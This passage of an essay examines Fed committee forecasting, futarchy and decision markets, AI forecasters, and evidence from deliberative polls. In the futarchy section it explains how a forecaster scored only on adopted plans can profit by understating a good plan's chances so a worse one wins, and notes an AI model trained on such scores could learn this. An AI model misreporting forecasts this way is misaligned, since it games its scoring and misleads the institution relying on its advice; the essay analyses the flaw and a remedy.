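A lower θ means more distrust. If θ is 2, the worst v is 2/3 and the best a is 4/3. A committee that believed inflation was heading for 2.67 points above target would make the same choice. If the staff are right, 2.67 is a bad forecast, but acting on it raises the loss only from 2 to 2.22. If inflation is heading for 4 points above target, the extra tightening cuts the loss from 10 to 8.89. If the staff had overestimated inflation, the extra tightening would increase the loss. If θ is below 1, the imagined opponent can do unlimited damage whatever the committee chooses, so distrust needs a limit.

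Ellison and Sargent simulated a committee of this kind in a small model of the US economy and ran Romer and Romer's regression on the results. For inflation, the staff forecast received a weight of 1.22 and the committee's −0.16, close to the estimates from real data. A committee that was using its information well could therefore have produced the pattern that Romer and Romer criticise.

It is less clear that the real committee was doing this. On average, its forecasts were 0.13 points above the staff's on inflation but 0.06 points below on unemployment, and low unemployment seems an unlikely worst case. Ellison and Sargent reply that in their model, high inflation together with low unemployment can signal worse trouble later. They found values for two distrust parameters that reproduce both averages. Other values put the committee's unemployment forecast above the staff's, which Brookings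 found was more often the case in later years. Because the model can fit either result, it is hard to test with these averages.

Greenspan's 1991 remarks also sound like an ordinary forecast, since he gave reasons to expect lower inflation. Ellison and Sargent acknowledge that it is debatable whether people inside the Fed see their work as the theory describes.

Even if the theory is right, the committee could insure against a bad outcome without changing its forecast. It could publish its best estimate and then explain how much extra tightening it wanted in case the staff were wrong. Outsiders could then check the forecast and debate the extra tightening separately.

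### What the talking does

Forecast records can't show whether committees make better decisions, because nobody knows what the economy would have done under a different interest rate. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, and John Morgan therefore ran a laboratory experiment. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), Princeton students set interest rates in a simulated economy, alone and in groups of five that could talk freely. They tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% over 20 quarters, while a hidden change pushed the economy off course. Groups reacted as quickly as individuals and scored higher. In a companion game about guessing the contents of an urn, groups had almost the same advantage, scoring 86.8 points to individuals' 83.7.

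The groups could both talk and combine their judgements, so the scores alone don't show which helped. The published version of *Are two heads better than one?* reports that groups did not simply follow their average, median or best player, and infers from this that interaction mattered.

A Bank of England experiment measured the effect of discussion separately from the effect of voting. In *Committees Versus Individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) had 170 students play a similar game alone and in 34 committees, with the median vote setting the interest rate. Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. The same committees averaged 67 when members could talk and 69 when they could see only each other's anonymous votes. Part of the committees' advantage came from outvoting bad players, and the rest apparently came from seeing what others chose.

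This result is a serious challenge to the view that discussion explains a committee's success, though the game left out much of what discussion might be for. All the players had the same data and the same scoring rule, so they had no private facts to share or goals to dispute. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff also had different results.

Discussion at the Fed changed when members learned that the public would read transcripts of it. In October 1993, most of them discovered that the Fed had kept transcripts of past meetings. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned that publicity would turn the debate into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

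Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after. In the policy discussion, members used about 30% more words and 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have read out more prepared speeches and argued less. Some of this may reflect changes in the economy or the Fed's light editing of later transcripts, so the researchers also compared newcomers with veterans, whose reputations depended less on what they said next.

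Compared with the veterans, newcomers brought more numbers and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy. In the policy discussion, the newcomers asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. The topics they raised also became better predictors of what other members later discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation outweighed the pressure to conform. That may be right, but influence over topics is an indirect measure, and the study does not test whether the committee set better interest rates.

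### What the Fed's record supports

There is reasonable evidence that the committee weighs risks as well as forecasts. Donald Kohn, who joined it in 2002, described how it cut rates to an unusually low level in 2003, partly as insurance against deflation. The most likely outcome alone might not have justified the cut. However, a single governor could also have cut rates for this reason, and nobody has shown that 19 people talking would choose the size of such a cut better than one governor would.

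The record contains less evidence of the committee choosing goals. Congress has already given the Fed its broad aims of stable prices and maximum employment, which leaves the committee to decide how to trade them off. Romer and Romer observe that much of the policy discussion concerns the likely results of an action rather than which results are more desirable. Members may be settling the trade-off indirectly when they argue about the forecast, but if so, outsiders will struggle to tell disagreements about values from disagreements about facts.

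The Fed explains its decisions and answers for them. It sends Congress a report twice a year, the chairman testifies about it, and the transcripts eventually show who argued for what. AI simulations of the committee might predict its votes, but they would not give Congress anyone to question. A single official can be answerable too. Until 1997, Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, an elected minister, set interest rates and answered for them to Parliament. The Fed's discussions may give its officials better reasons to offer Congress, but none of these studies tests whether their explanations are better than those of someone who decided alone.

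## Can facts be left to forecasters and values to voters?

Romer and Romer would have limited the Fed's committee to choosing among options whose results its staff had forecast. Futarchy, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, would take away that choice too. Its slogan, from *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007), is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". If this division works, people need to reason together only about goals and can leave the rest to forecasters.

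The proposal rests on three assumptions: that democracies fail mainly because they don't use what some people already know, that speculative markets are the best way to pool such knowledge, and that anyone can tell afterwards whether a nation has become rich and happy or poor and miserable. There is decent evidence for the claim about markets. Hanson cites a comparison in which betting markets predicted US presidential elections better than major polls 451 times out of 596.

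### How futarchy works

Representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which Hanson calls GDP+. It might start from GDP and add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness. Government agencies would publish its value each year, and traders would bet on it.

Suppose that GDP+ runs from 0 to 1 and someone proposes deepening a port. Two markets open, both trading an asset that pays the value of GDP+ in dollars. In one, the exchange cancels all trades and refunds the money if the proposal fails. In the other, it does so if the proposal passes. A trader who pays 60 cents in the first market gains 4 cents if the proposal passes and GDP+ turns out to be 0.64. If it fails, she gets her 60 cents back. She can therefore ignore every future in which the port stays as it is, and the price shows what traders expect GDP+ to be if the proposal passes. The rule is then:

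> adopt policy N if E(W given N) is clearly higher than E(W given Q)

W is welfare, Q is the status quo, and E is the expected value. The word "clearly" keeps random price movements from making law.

A single stadium would hardly affect national welfare, so traders would instead approve a general policy for stadiums, under which each one could be judged by a narrower measure such as its profits. Hanson argues that if rich people tried to get a policy adopted by pushing up its price, other traders would profit by pushing it back down, so on average manipulators can only add noise.

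An AI forecaster could replace the markets by estimating both expected values directly. This would be inexpensive, and it would work for questions too obscure to attract traders. *Foresight Arena* (2026) already scores AI agents' forecasts on Polymarket questions without letting them place bets. But anyone who thinks a market price is wrong can bet against it, while people can challenge a model's estimate only if the institution gives them another way to do so.

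Refunds also create a problem that would carry over to AI forecasters. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by causing a worse option to win. Suppose that plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B a 5% chance, and that a forecaster receives a Brier score, where lower is better, only for the plan the institution adopts. If the forecaster is honest about both plans, the institution adopts plan A and the forecaster's expected score is 0.24. If the forecaster instead gives plan A a 1% chance, the institution adopts plan B and never tests the false forecast, while the honest 5% forecast for plan B has an expected score of 0.0475.

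A model trained on such scores could learn to give bad advice in this way. One remedy in the theoretical literature is to choose a plan at random some of the time, so that every forecast has a chance of being tested. But an institution may not want to adopt a plan it expects to fail just to discourage its forecaster from misreporting.

### The case for keeping values out of the forecast

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the best formal argument for dividing the work. Designers can build a user's values into a model during training, for example by penalising some errors more than others. Or they can train it only to give accurate probabilities and let users apply their values afterwards.

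Suppose a food-safety agency must decide which factories to close because of possible contamination. A needless closure costs 1 and a missed contamination costs 4. If the chance of contamination is q, closing a factory has an expected cost of (1 − q) × 1 and leaving it open has an expected cost of q × 4. The agency should therefore follow this rule:

> close the factory if q is at least 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%

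Suppose that half the factories have a 10% chance of contamination and half have a 30% chance. If the model outputs these probabilities, the agency closes only the riskier factories, for an average loss of 0.55. If the agency later decides that a missed contamination is nine times as bad as a needless closure, it can lower the threshold to 10% and keep the same model.

Building the costs into training can change what the model learns as well as what it reports. Gans explains that weighted penalties, combined with the usual controls on a model's complexity, can make its predictions more alike. In the extreme case, the model would give every factory the same 20%. The agency's average cost would then be 0.8 whether it closed all the factories or none, and it could not distinguish between them by changing its threshold.

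Gans proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained without preferences is at least as good as one trained with them for every user who maximises expected utility, whatever that user values. This supports an important part of Hanson's division. Voters with different values can share one forecaster, and they can change their minds without training a new one. The main theorem covers outcomes with two possible values and requires that building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning fine distinctions. Some common ways of weighting errors violate that condition.

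The theorem also assumes that users apply the best decision rule. If the agency's officials closed a factory only when contamination was more likely than not, they would close none, and their average cost would be 0.8 even with the better model. A system that gave them a list of factories to close would serve them better, provided it used the right costs and distinguished between the two groups. Gans shows that building preferences into the system can be better when people find it hard to work with probabilities.

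But then the system's designers decide how much worse a missed contamination is than a needless closure, and the officials may not notice. Many AI forecasters already contain such choices because they run on chatbots that companies trained on human ratings. Gans treats this as another way of building in preferences, which helps when everyone shares a stable goal but reduces flexibility when goals differ. An institution that wants to keep its values separate from its forecasts needs people who can state and apply those values.

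### When the decision gives something away

Futarchy compares conditional forecasts, which can mislead when a decision reveals information. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines the chair of Tesla using two conditional prediction markets to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. If the board would fire him only after discovering something terrible, Tesla's expected share price given his dismissal will be low, even if the company would do better without him.

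A game with two coins, also from Dynomight, shows the size of the effect. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on both coins. When the market closes, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 for each bet on it if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the organisers reveal which way coin B lands before they close the market.

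If the market closes first, coin B is ahead (for reasons that will appear), so the organisers flip it, and it lands heads 59% of the time. If the secret comes out first, they flip coin B only if it is the kind that lands heads, and otherwise refund the bets. The fair price of a bet on coin B before anyone knows the secret is therefore the chance that the bet stands and wins, divided by the chance that it stands:

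> (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74

Traders are right to pay 74 cents for coin B, so it has the higher price, and the organisers flip it whenever the market closes first, even though it is the worse coin. That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But if coin B had only a 45% chance of being the heads kind, its fair price would be 62 cents, still higher than coin A's.

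When Bolton Bailey ran a simpler version with real bettors, they priced coin B far above coin A. They corrected the prices after Bailey revealed the coin's nature a day before the market closed.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are biased when new information comes out after traders set a price but before someone decides. He thinks institutions can avoid this by letting the price determine the decision immediately, or by letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade too. If the timing of the decision is uncertain, the institution can hold a new market at each possible decision time, with waiting as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that futarchy could randomly reject about 5% of the policies it would otherwise adopt, to show what happens without them. He also argues from a simple model that serious distortions are rare.

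This reply works for the coins, but it works less well when many traders each know a little, because the closing price then reveals what the others knew, and earlier traders have to allow for that. A short trading period reduces this effect without removing it.

The reply also suits futarchy better than an institution that only takes advice. A council that makes the final decision itself would have to tell its forecaster everything that might sway that decision, including what it learns in its own meetings. The council could instead ask an AI system what would happen if it adopted a plan, regardless of its reasons for doing so. But if the system's developers score it on the results of decisions people actually made, a forecast conditional on the plan being adopted will still score better.

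### Values inside the question

Even with a perfect causal forecaster, someone must choose which outcome to forecast, and Gans's theorem applies only after that choice. The choice includes how much to discount the future. Hanson's simplest version of GDP+ discounts it by a few percent a year. Suppose a policy is forecast to bring a benefit of 1 now and a loss of 3 in fifty years. On that same forecast, the policy passes at a discount rate of 3%, because the loss counts as 0.68 today, but fails at 1%, because the loss counts as 1.82.

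Whoever defines the measure also has to decide whose losses count, and by how much. Another version of GDP+ adds up the square roots of groups' incomes, which gives extra weight to gains by poorer groups. If one group has 100 and another has 25, a policy that moves 11 from the richer to the poorer raises the total from 15 to about 15.4. But if officials group people by region, and every region has the same mix of rich and poor, a transfer from rich to poor may not change the measure at all. Hanson suggests that people anywhere in the world might get a weight of 10%, and allies, possible children and likely migrants 50%.

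Hanson openly leaves such value choices to representatives, so the need for them is no objection to futarchy. It is less clear whether representatives can make these choices before they know which cases will arise. For example, a discount rate that seems sensible for roads may seem reckless for nuclear waste. Hanson would have representatives build the measure gradually, starting with GDP and debating each change by comparing the choices that would follow from the old and new definitions in real or imaginary cases.

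As a safeguard against mistakes in the measure, a policy also fails if prices in another market clearly indicate that it would reduce welfare as representatives will define it a year later. Someone who spots a flaw in GDP+ can profit by betting that representatives will correct it. This is ingenious, but it depends on people making the correction, because traders can anticipate the result of a debate about the measure only if one is going to take place. The safeguard also misses any flaw that representatives take longer than a year to fix.

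In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson answers the complaint that no single measure can capture everything people value. He argues that consistent choices require putting all values on one scale, so every consistent system faces the same difficulty. He responds similarly to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it, by noting that politicians already aim at votes.

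Both answers are only partly convincing. A legislature can agree to build both a port and a hospital without agreeing on how to weigh one against the other, whereas futarchy needs those weights set in advance. Voters can also punish a government for a harm that nobody foresaw, while GDP+ counts only what its definition includes.

In practice, a few people may make these choices. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) discusses futarchy in DAOs, online organisations whose members usually govern by voting with digital tokens. It warns that a handful of parties might decide the form of a futarchy question and the values in it, even if members approve it in a routine vote. A council clerk who writes the question for an AI forecaster would have similar power.

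Some people also care how a result comes about. A family facing relocation from a flood zone may want a hearing even if it would not change the decision. Hanson allows GDP+ to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so the measure could include a penalty for each relocation carried out without a hearing. It could also penalise violations of rights, though a large enough economic gain would outweigh the penalty. For firmer protection, courts could reject any policy that violated a constitutional right.

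But courts would also have to strike down definitions of welfare that treat a policy as if it were a value, for example by including a bonus for building a particular road. The family may regard a hearing as valuable in itself, while a critic calls it a costly procedure that markets should judge by its effects. A judge would have to weigh reasons to decide who is right, because a forecast of the effects would not settle the dispute.

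Hanson, however, thinks the proposal's biggest weakness is that it would make hypocrisy harder (*Systems of governance built on prediction markets*, Clearer Thinking podcast, 2023). Voters may like politicians who condemn prostitution without wanting the police to stamp it out. If representatives gave its frequency a large negative weight in GDP+, the result would be harsh enforcement, and voters might turn against the system.

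### Trials so far

The best-documented recent trial took place at Optimism, which runs a blockchain network. From March to June 2025, it let a futarchy contest and its usual Grants Council each pick five of the same 22 projects for grants of 100,000 tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of assets that users deposited in the projects on its network. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

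The two methods agreed on two projects. Deposits in futarchy's picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's, mainly because of a single project the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. Futarchy's picks included the two best performers and also the worst. *InfoFi Domain*, a report by the market's builders, reports a gain of $61.50 per token in the futarchy group and $0.28 in the council's, but the ratio is not very informative because one project accounts for most of the difference.

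The forecasts were poor. Traders expected deposits in the five winning projects to rise by about $239 million, but a participant in the discussion of Optimism's report put the actual rise at about $31 million. Traders were betting play money, so they had little reason to be careful, and people connected with a project could gain from a high forecast if it helped the project win a grant. Traders ranked Rocket Pool first and predicted a rise of $59 million, but its deposits stayed at zero. People had been confused about whether the measure counted assets that Rocket Pool issued or only assets deposited in it.

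The contest also had forecasters predict how much each project would grow if it received a grant, when the organisation needed to know how much difference the grant would make. A project that was going to grow anyway could therefore win. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cutoff and found that the grants' apparent effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for earlier trends. With 22 projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. A critic from the council's side objected, in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, that most of the growth came from rising asset prices.

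Selection effects were a problem in a smaller experiment, in which traders predicted how Clément Lesaege would rate films if he watched them. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that he gave four of the five films between 23 and 37 points. The market came closest on *Demolition Man*, the only one he had picked himself, where the closing price was 61 and he gave it 76. Kleros, which works on online dispute resolution, partly attributes the errors to people's tendency to watch films they expect to enjoy. It let Lesaege choose the candidate films for the next session.

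None of this shows that futarchy would fail in a government that used real money and a better measure. But the Optimism trial had a single numerical goal and an 84-day horizon, and its organisers still had trouble asking the right question.

### Which decisions can be divided

Hanson proposes monetary policy as an early use. Each week, three markets would price the results of raising, lowering or keeping interest rates. One possible measure of those results is economic growth minus unemployment minus inflation in each of the next forty quarters, with a penalty for sudden changes. Many people would dispute that a percentage point of unemployment is as bad as a point of inflation, as this measure assumes, but Congress could debate the weights in public.

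Leaving facts to forecasters and values to voters is most promising for decisions that recur often, offer a few clear options and produce results that officials can measure within a few years, such as choosing a contractor to resurface roads or deciding which factories to inspect first. People also have to agree on how to measure the results, or at least accept a measure that their representatives set beforehand, and the forecasters must know whatever the decision-makers know.

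Local uses carry a risk of corruption. Hanson thinks people will rarely manage to falsify measures of national welfare for profit, but a single reading is easier to falsify. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) mentions recent scandals over manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. Replacing the market with an AI forecaster would remove the bets, but a contractor who wanted the work would still have a motive to tamper with the figures.

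Many important political questions are hard to split into facts for forecasters and values for voters. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, lists examples such as whether an American attempt at nation-building in Venezuela would work well or backfire. People would first have to agree on what "working well" means, for whom and by what date, and they might change their answer as events unfolded. Forecasts of casualties, costs or migration can still inform the decision, but representatives may not know how to weigh these outcomes until they have to think about a particular case.

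## Does deliberation find out what people value?

Futarchy needs representatives who can say what matters before they know which choices will come up. Many defenders of deliberation doubt that people can do this. They think people work out their values partly by discussing real choices with others, so an institution that skipped discussion would have no finished values to give its forecasters.

This view combines three claims, and the flood decision shows how they differ. A resident who favours the wall may hear a neighbour describe the last evacuation and realise that she cares most about never having to carry her father downstairs in the dark. She already had this value, and has learned that it implies she should prefer relocation. Another resident may not know how to weigh losing a street against a year in temporary housing until the meeting forces him to decide. In deciding, he forms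 a value he did not have before. Finally, the town may stay divided over the two plans, but everyone may come to agree that the dispute is about how much disruption to accept for how much safety.

A good interview might have found the woman's value without any meeting. The man had no value to report yet, so someone could at most have predicted what he would come to think.

### Why people might arrive without finished values

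In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987), the political theorist Bernard Manin objects to theories that treat citizens as already knowing what they want. He argues that people come to a political question with incomplete information and conflicting desires, and often don't notice the conflict. For example, a resident may want low taxes and complete safety, and realize only at a public meeting that she can't have both. Manin concludes that a decision's legitimacy comes from the process in which people form their wills, since they had no settled wills beforehand.

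Economic models usually assume that each person has a complete and consistent ranking of the options. In *Toward a Deliberative Model of Democratic Legitimacy* (1996), the philosopher Seyla Benhabib argues that such a ranking is more likely to result from deliberation than to precede it. Someone who speaks in public has to give reasons that others could accept, so she has to consider the question from their point of view, and this may change what she wants.

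Both arguments are convincing for unfamiliar choices but weaker for familiar ones. Most people know without deliberating, for example, that they don't want to be flooded. Even when someone's ranking is incomplete, discussion may not complete it any better than thinking alone would.

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that values need a further test. In his view, judging that something is worth having partly means predicting that people who get it will be glad of it on reflection, so they have to live with the result to find out whether the prediction was right. Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) develops the idea by treating laws as experiments, and elections, protest and public debate as ways for citizens to report how the experiments went. Families who left the flood zone could say two years later whether the move had been as bad as they feared, and the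 council could then use a different w for the next street.

This test is slow, and it can mislead. People adapt to losses, so a family that says it is content may have got used to a worse life. The test also comes too late for a decision a town makes only once. On Dewey's view, people therefore still need discussion to pick out values worth trying. He wanted "discussion, consultation and persuasion" to come before a vote (quoted in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*).

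### What deliberative polls have found

Researchers use a deliberative poll to measure how opinions change. They survey a random sample of people, send them briefing papers with arguments on each side, and bring them together, usually for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with a neutral moderator and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the same survey questions again in private. They don't vote or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to follow the group.

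James Fishkin, who devised the method and owns its trademark, co-wrote most of the studies below. The best known is America in One Room, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019, 526 registered voters met at a hotel in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same surveys without attending.

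Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, the parties started far apart. Most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion were on opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party gave the most extreme score at its own end. Some of the largest changes were:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
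| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The parties' average scores moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. People did not always move towards the middle. Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee admissions, but the gap still shrank because Republicans moved much further in the same direction. Participants also warmed to the opposing party. On a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of the Republican party rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of the Democratic party from 20 to 35.

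These are large changes for one weekend, but opinions about policies depend on beliefs about their effects as well as on values, so either p or u in the decision rule may have changed. Democrats worried about the cost of some economic proposals and about the national debt, so those who turned against the newborn bond may have wanted the same things as before but decided that it was an expensive way to get them. The changes on immigration are more likely to reflect a change in values, because participants talked about relatives and acquaintances who were in the country illegally. But participants also learn facts from hearing about these people's lives, and the questionnaires can't separate the two effects.

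Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed participants and a control group for more than a year. After ten months, participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, and the lasting effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared them with the control group. The researchers reply that a consultation collects people's judgement while the arguments are fresh, so it doesn't matter much if they later change their minds.

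That is a fair defence of using the results as advice, but it fits less well with the idea that participants had discovered what they wanted all along, since such a discovery should last until the following summer. They may have forgotten the arguments or gone back to one-sided news, or the weekend itself may have swayed them.

Participants' voting differed from the control group's for longer. Just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Part of this gap may exist because people willing to travel to Dallas differed from the control group. But participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the weekend made them more engaged citizens. If so, it changed how they took part in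 politics for longer than it changed their views on any particular policy.

### Is it the talk or the briefing papers?

Participants in a deliberative poll get briefing papers, access to experts and time to think, so conversation might account for little of the change in their views. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a 2002 experiment that tested this with 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. They discussed whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Everyone received briefing papers on both questions. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to discuss the airport first and the rest to discuss tax first, and surveyed everyone before they switched.

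On a scale from −1 to 1, residents who had just discussed tax moved 0.313 away from full local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. Those who had discussed the airport moved 0.012 in the opposite direction, though they had the same papers. After they went on to discuss tax, they moved 0.318 towards sharing. This is good evidence that the sessions affected residents' views, though each session included questions to experts as well as conversation among residents.

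The result for the airport was different. People who discussed it first moved 0.168 towards ending passenger flights and the others moved 0.085, a difference that could easily be chance. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and only seven on tax sharing. Farrar and colleagues suspect that people had done much of their thinking about the airport before the weekend.

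A larger experiment in Tanzania had a similar result on an unfamiliar issue. The country had recently discovered natural gas worth about fifteen times its GDP. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,000 adults. Some were shown a documentary about the gas, and others were shown it and then deliberated for two days. About 400 people attended the deliberation, according to the Center for Global Development. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only those who deliberated changed their opinions measurably. They became more supportive of independent oversight of the revenue and of limits on government borrowing, and much less supportive of cash payments to households. They still wanted to spend the money quickly.

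The Tanzanian study also bears on Sunstein's worry that people who leave a meeting with new values may just have followed someone confident. The researchers randomly assigned participants and moderators to small groups and found no sign that people drifted towards the views of their group's initial majority, its men, its wealthier members or its moderator.

Goodin and Niemeyer give more credit to private thought in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*. They studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. This was only one jury, and because the information came first, there may have been less left to change by the time the discussion began. The jurors may also have thought harder because they expected to have to explain themselves. Still, the finding suggests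 that an institution could get some of the benefit of deliberation by giving people good information and a reason to think about it.

### When like-minded people deliberate

Outside a deliberative poll, people mostly discuss politics with others who agree with them. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. In groups drawn from a single city, they discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. The shift also appeared in their anonymous answers, so politeness towards the group doesn't fully explain it.

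The Dallas organisers had tried to prevent this. They mixed the parties in each group, and moderators raised arguments from the briefing papers that nobody had mentioned. The two studies are therefore compatible, but together they are a problem for the claim that deliberation reveals values, because a liberal from Boulder might have become more moderate on some issues in Dallas and more extreme on the same issues at home.

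The Dallas answer would probably be closer to her real values, because she would have heard both sides. But that conclusion relies on a judgement about what counts as a fair hearing, and we can't get that judgement from a before-and-after survey. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue more generally that people's preferences depend on the setting in which someone asks about them. They would use any summary of the public's will as a guide to the general direction people favour, rather than as a fixed record of what they want.

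### How agreement on the question can help

People may also gain from deliberating without changing their minds about which option is best. Suppose that the flood town has added a third plan, raising the houses on stilts, and that three residents rank the plans from best to worst:

- Ana: wall, stilts, relocation
- Ben: stilts, relocation, wall
- Carla: relocation, wall, stilts

Ana and Carla prefer the wall to stilts. Ana and Ben prefer stilts to relocation. Ben and Carla prefer relocation to the wall. Every plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority's preferences are circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. The paradox gives power to whoever chooses the order of the votes. If the council first votes between the wall and stilts and then puts the winner against relocation, relocation wins. If it starts with stilts against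 relocation and then puts the winner against the wall, the wall wins.

Suppose the residents come to see the question as how much disruption to accept in return for safety. The wall disrupts least, relocation disrupts most, and stilts fall in between. Ana's and Ben's rankings already fit this order, because each likes a plan less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Carla's ranking doesn't fit, because she puts stilts, the middle option, last. If she accepts this view of the question and moves stilts up to second place, stilts beat the wall with Ben's and Carla's votes, and beat relocation with Ana's and Ben's. This removes the circle without changing anyone's first choice.

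Rankings that all fit one order in this way are called single-peaked. Perfect fit is unlikely in a large group, so List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measure how close a group comes:

> S = m / n

Here n is the number of people and m is the size of the largest group whose rankings fit a single order. For the three residents, S was 2/3 before Carla changed her ranking and 1 afterwards.

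List and colleagues calculated S before and after deliberation for 13 issues in nine deliberative polls, and found that it rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.13 on the ten less prominent issues, such as how to supply electricity in Texas, but did not rise overall on the three that people already knew well, including the future of the British monarchy. Participants' first choices became more alike on only four of the 13 issues. The option that would have beaten every other in a head-to-head vote changed on eight, so an institution that relied on the survey taken before deliberation would often have picked a different winner.

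S rose by 0.147 among the half of participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. This suggests that learning contributed to the pattern, which people could also produce by copying the rankings of politicians they trust. But better-informed people may differ in other ways too.

The practical value of a higher S is uncertain because several scholars think majority circles are rare in real politics. A shared order still helps people understand their options and makes the winner a natural compromise, but it can also hide an objection. Carla may have put stilts last because she uses a wheelchair and could not reach a raised front door. If the meeting persuades her to think only about disruption and safety, the rankings will fit a shared order more closely, but the council will lose a good reason to reject the plan or add a ramp.

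### Could a forecaster predict the change?

A sceptic can accept these findings and still think the meeting is unnecessary. If discussion changes opinions in regular ways, a forecaster can learn the pattern from past polls, such as South Korea's 2017 poll on nuclear power, and apply it to new questions. Some patterns are obvious. In Dallas, for example, Republicans softened their views on immigration and Democrats lost enthusiasm for expensive programmes.

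In the follow-up to the Dallas event, Fishkin and colleagues built a statistical model of how people in the control group intended to vote in 2020, using what they had said a year earlier about themselves, the parties, the candidates and the 26 disputed policies. The model fitted the control group well. It was also about right for most participants, but it underestimated support for Biden among those whose policy views had been moderately left of centre.

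The sceptic can reasonably answer that the model was trained only on people who had not deliberated. A model trained on people who had might have predicted the participants' votes better, and current AI systems can use much richer information than this one did. The result shows that ordinary survey data can be a poor guide to opinion after deliberation, but not that such opinion is unpredictable.

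Accurate predictions would seriously weaken the case for holding meetings to find out what people already want, because an institution could learn the same thing at lower cost. They would do less to weaken the claim that people form values by deliberating. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the undecided resident would settle on w = 4. Until he has thought about it, 4 is not his view, and he could not defend it to a neighbour or notice if it were too high. Likewise, a model might predict that the town would come to see the dispute as a trade-off between disruption and safety, but residents who had never had the discussion would still be arguing about different things. The council could still use the prediction by showing it to residents at the start of the meeting.

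### How alignment researchers use these ideas

Developers of AI systems face a version of the same problem. They train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then rewarding the model for answers like the preferred ones. This treats a quick choice as a measurement of something stable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons that a ranking leaves out, and that some values do not fit on a single scale. It proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, negotiated by the people affected. This negotiation would bring something like deliberation into the design of the system.

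Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the argument to institutions in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with what other people value. Edelman and colleagues therefore aim to align AI systems and institutions together, using what they call "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing wants and place a person's choices in their social setting.

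An ordinary preference model might record only that a resident rates relocation at −5, while a thick model might record that she values looking in on her elderly neighbours every day, which suggests moving the street's residents together. The idea is attractive but remains mostly a proposal. Nobody has yet shown that a council with thick models would make better decisions than one with a good survey and a public meeting.

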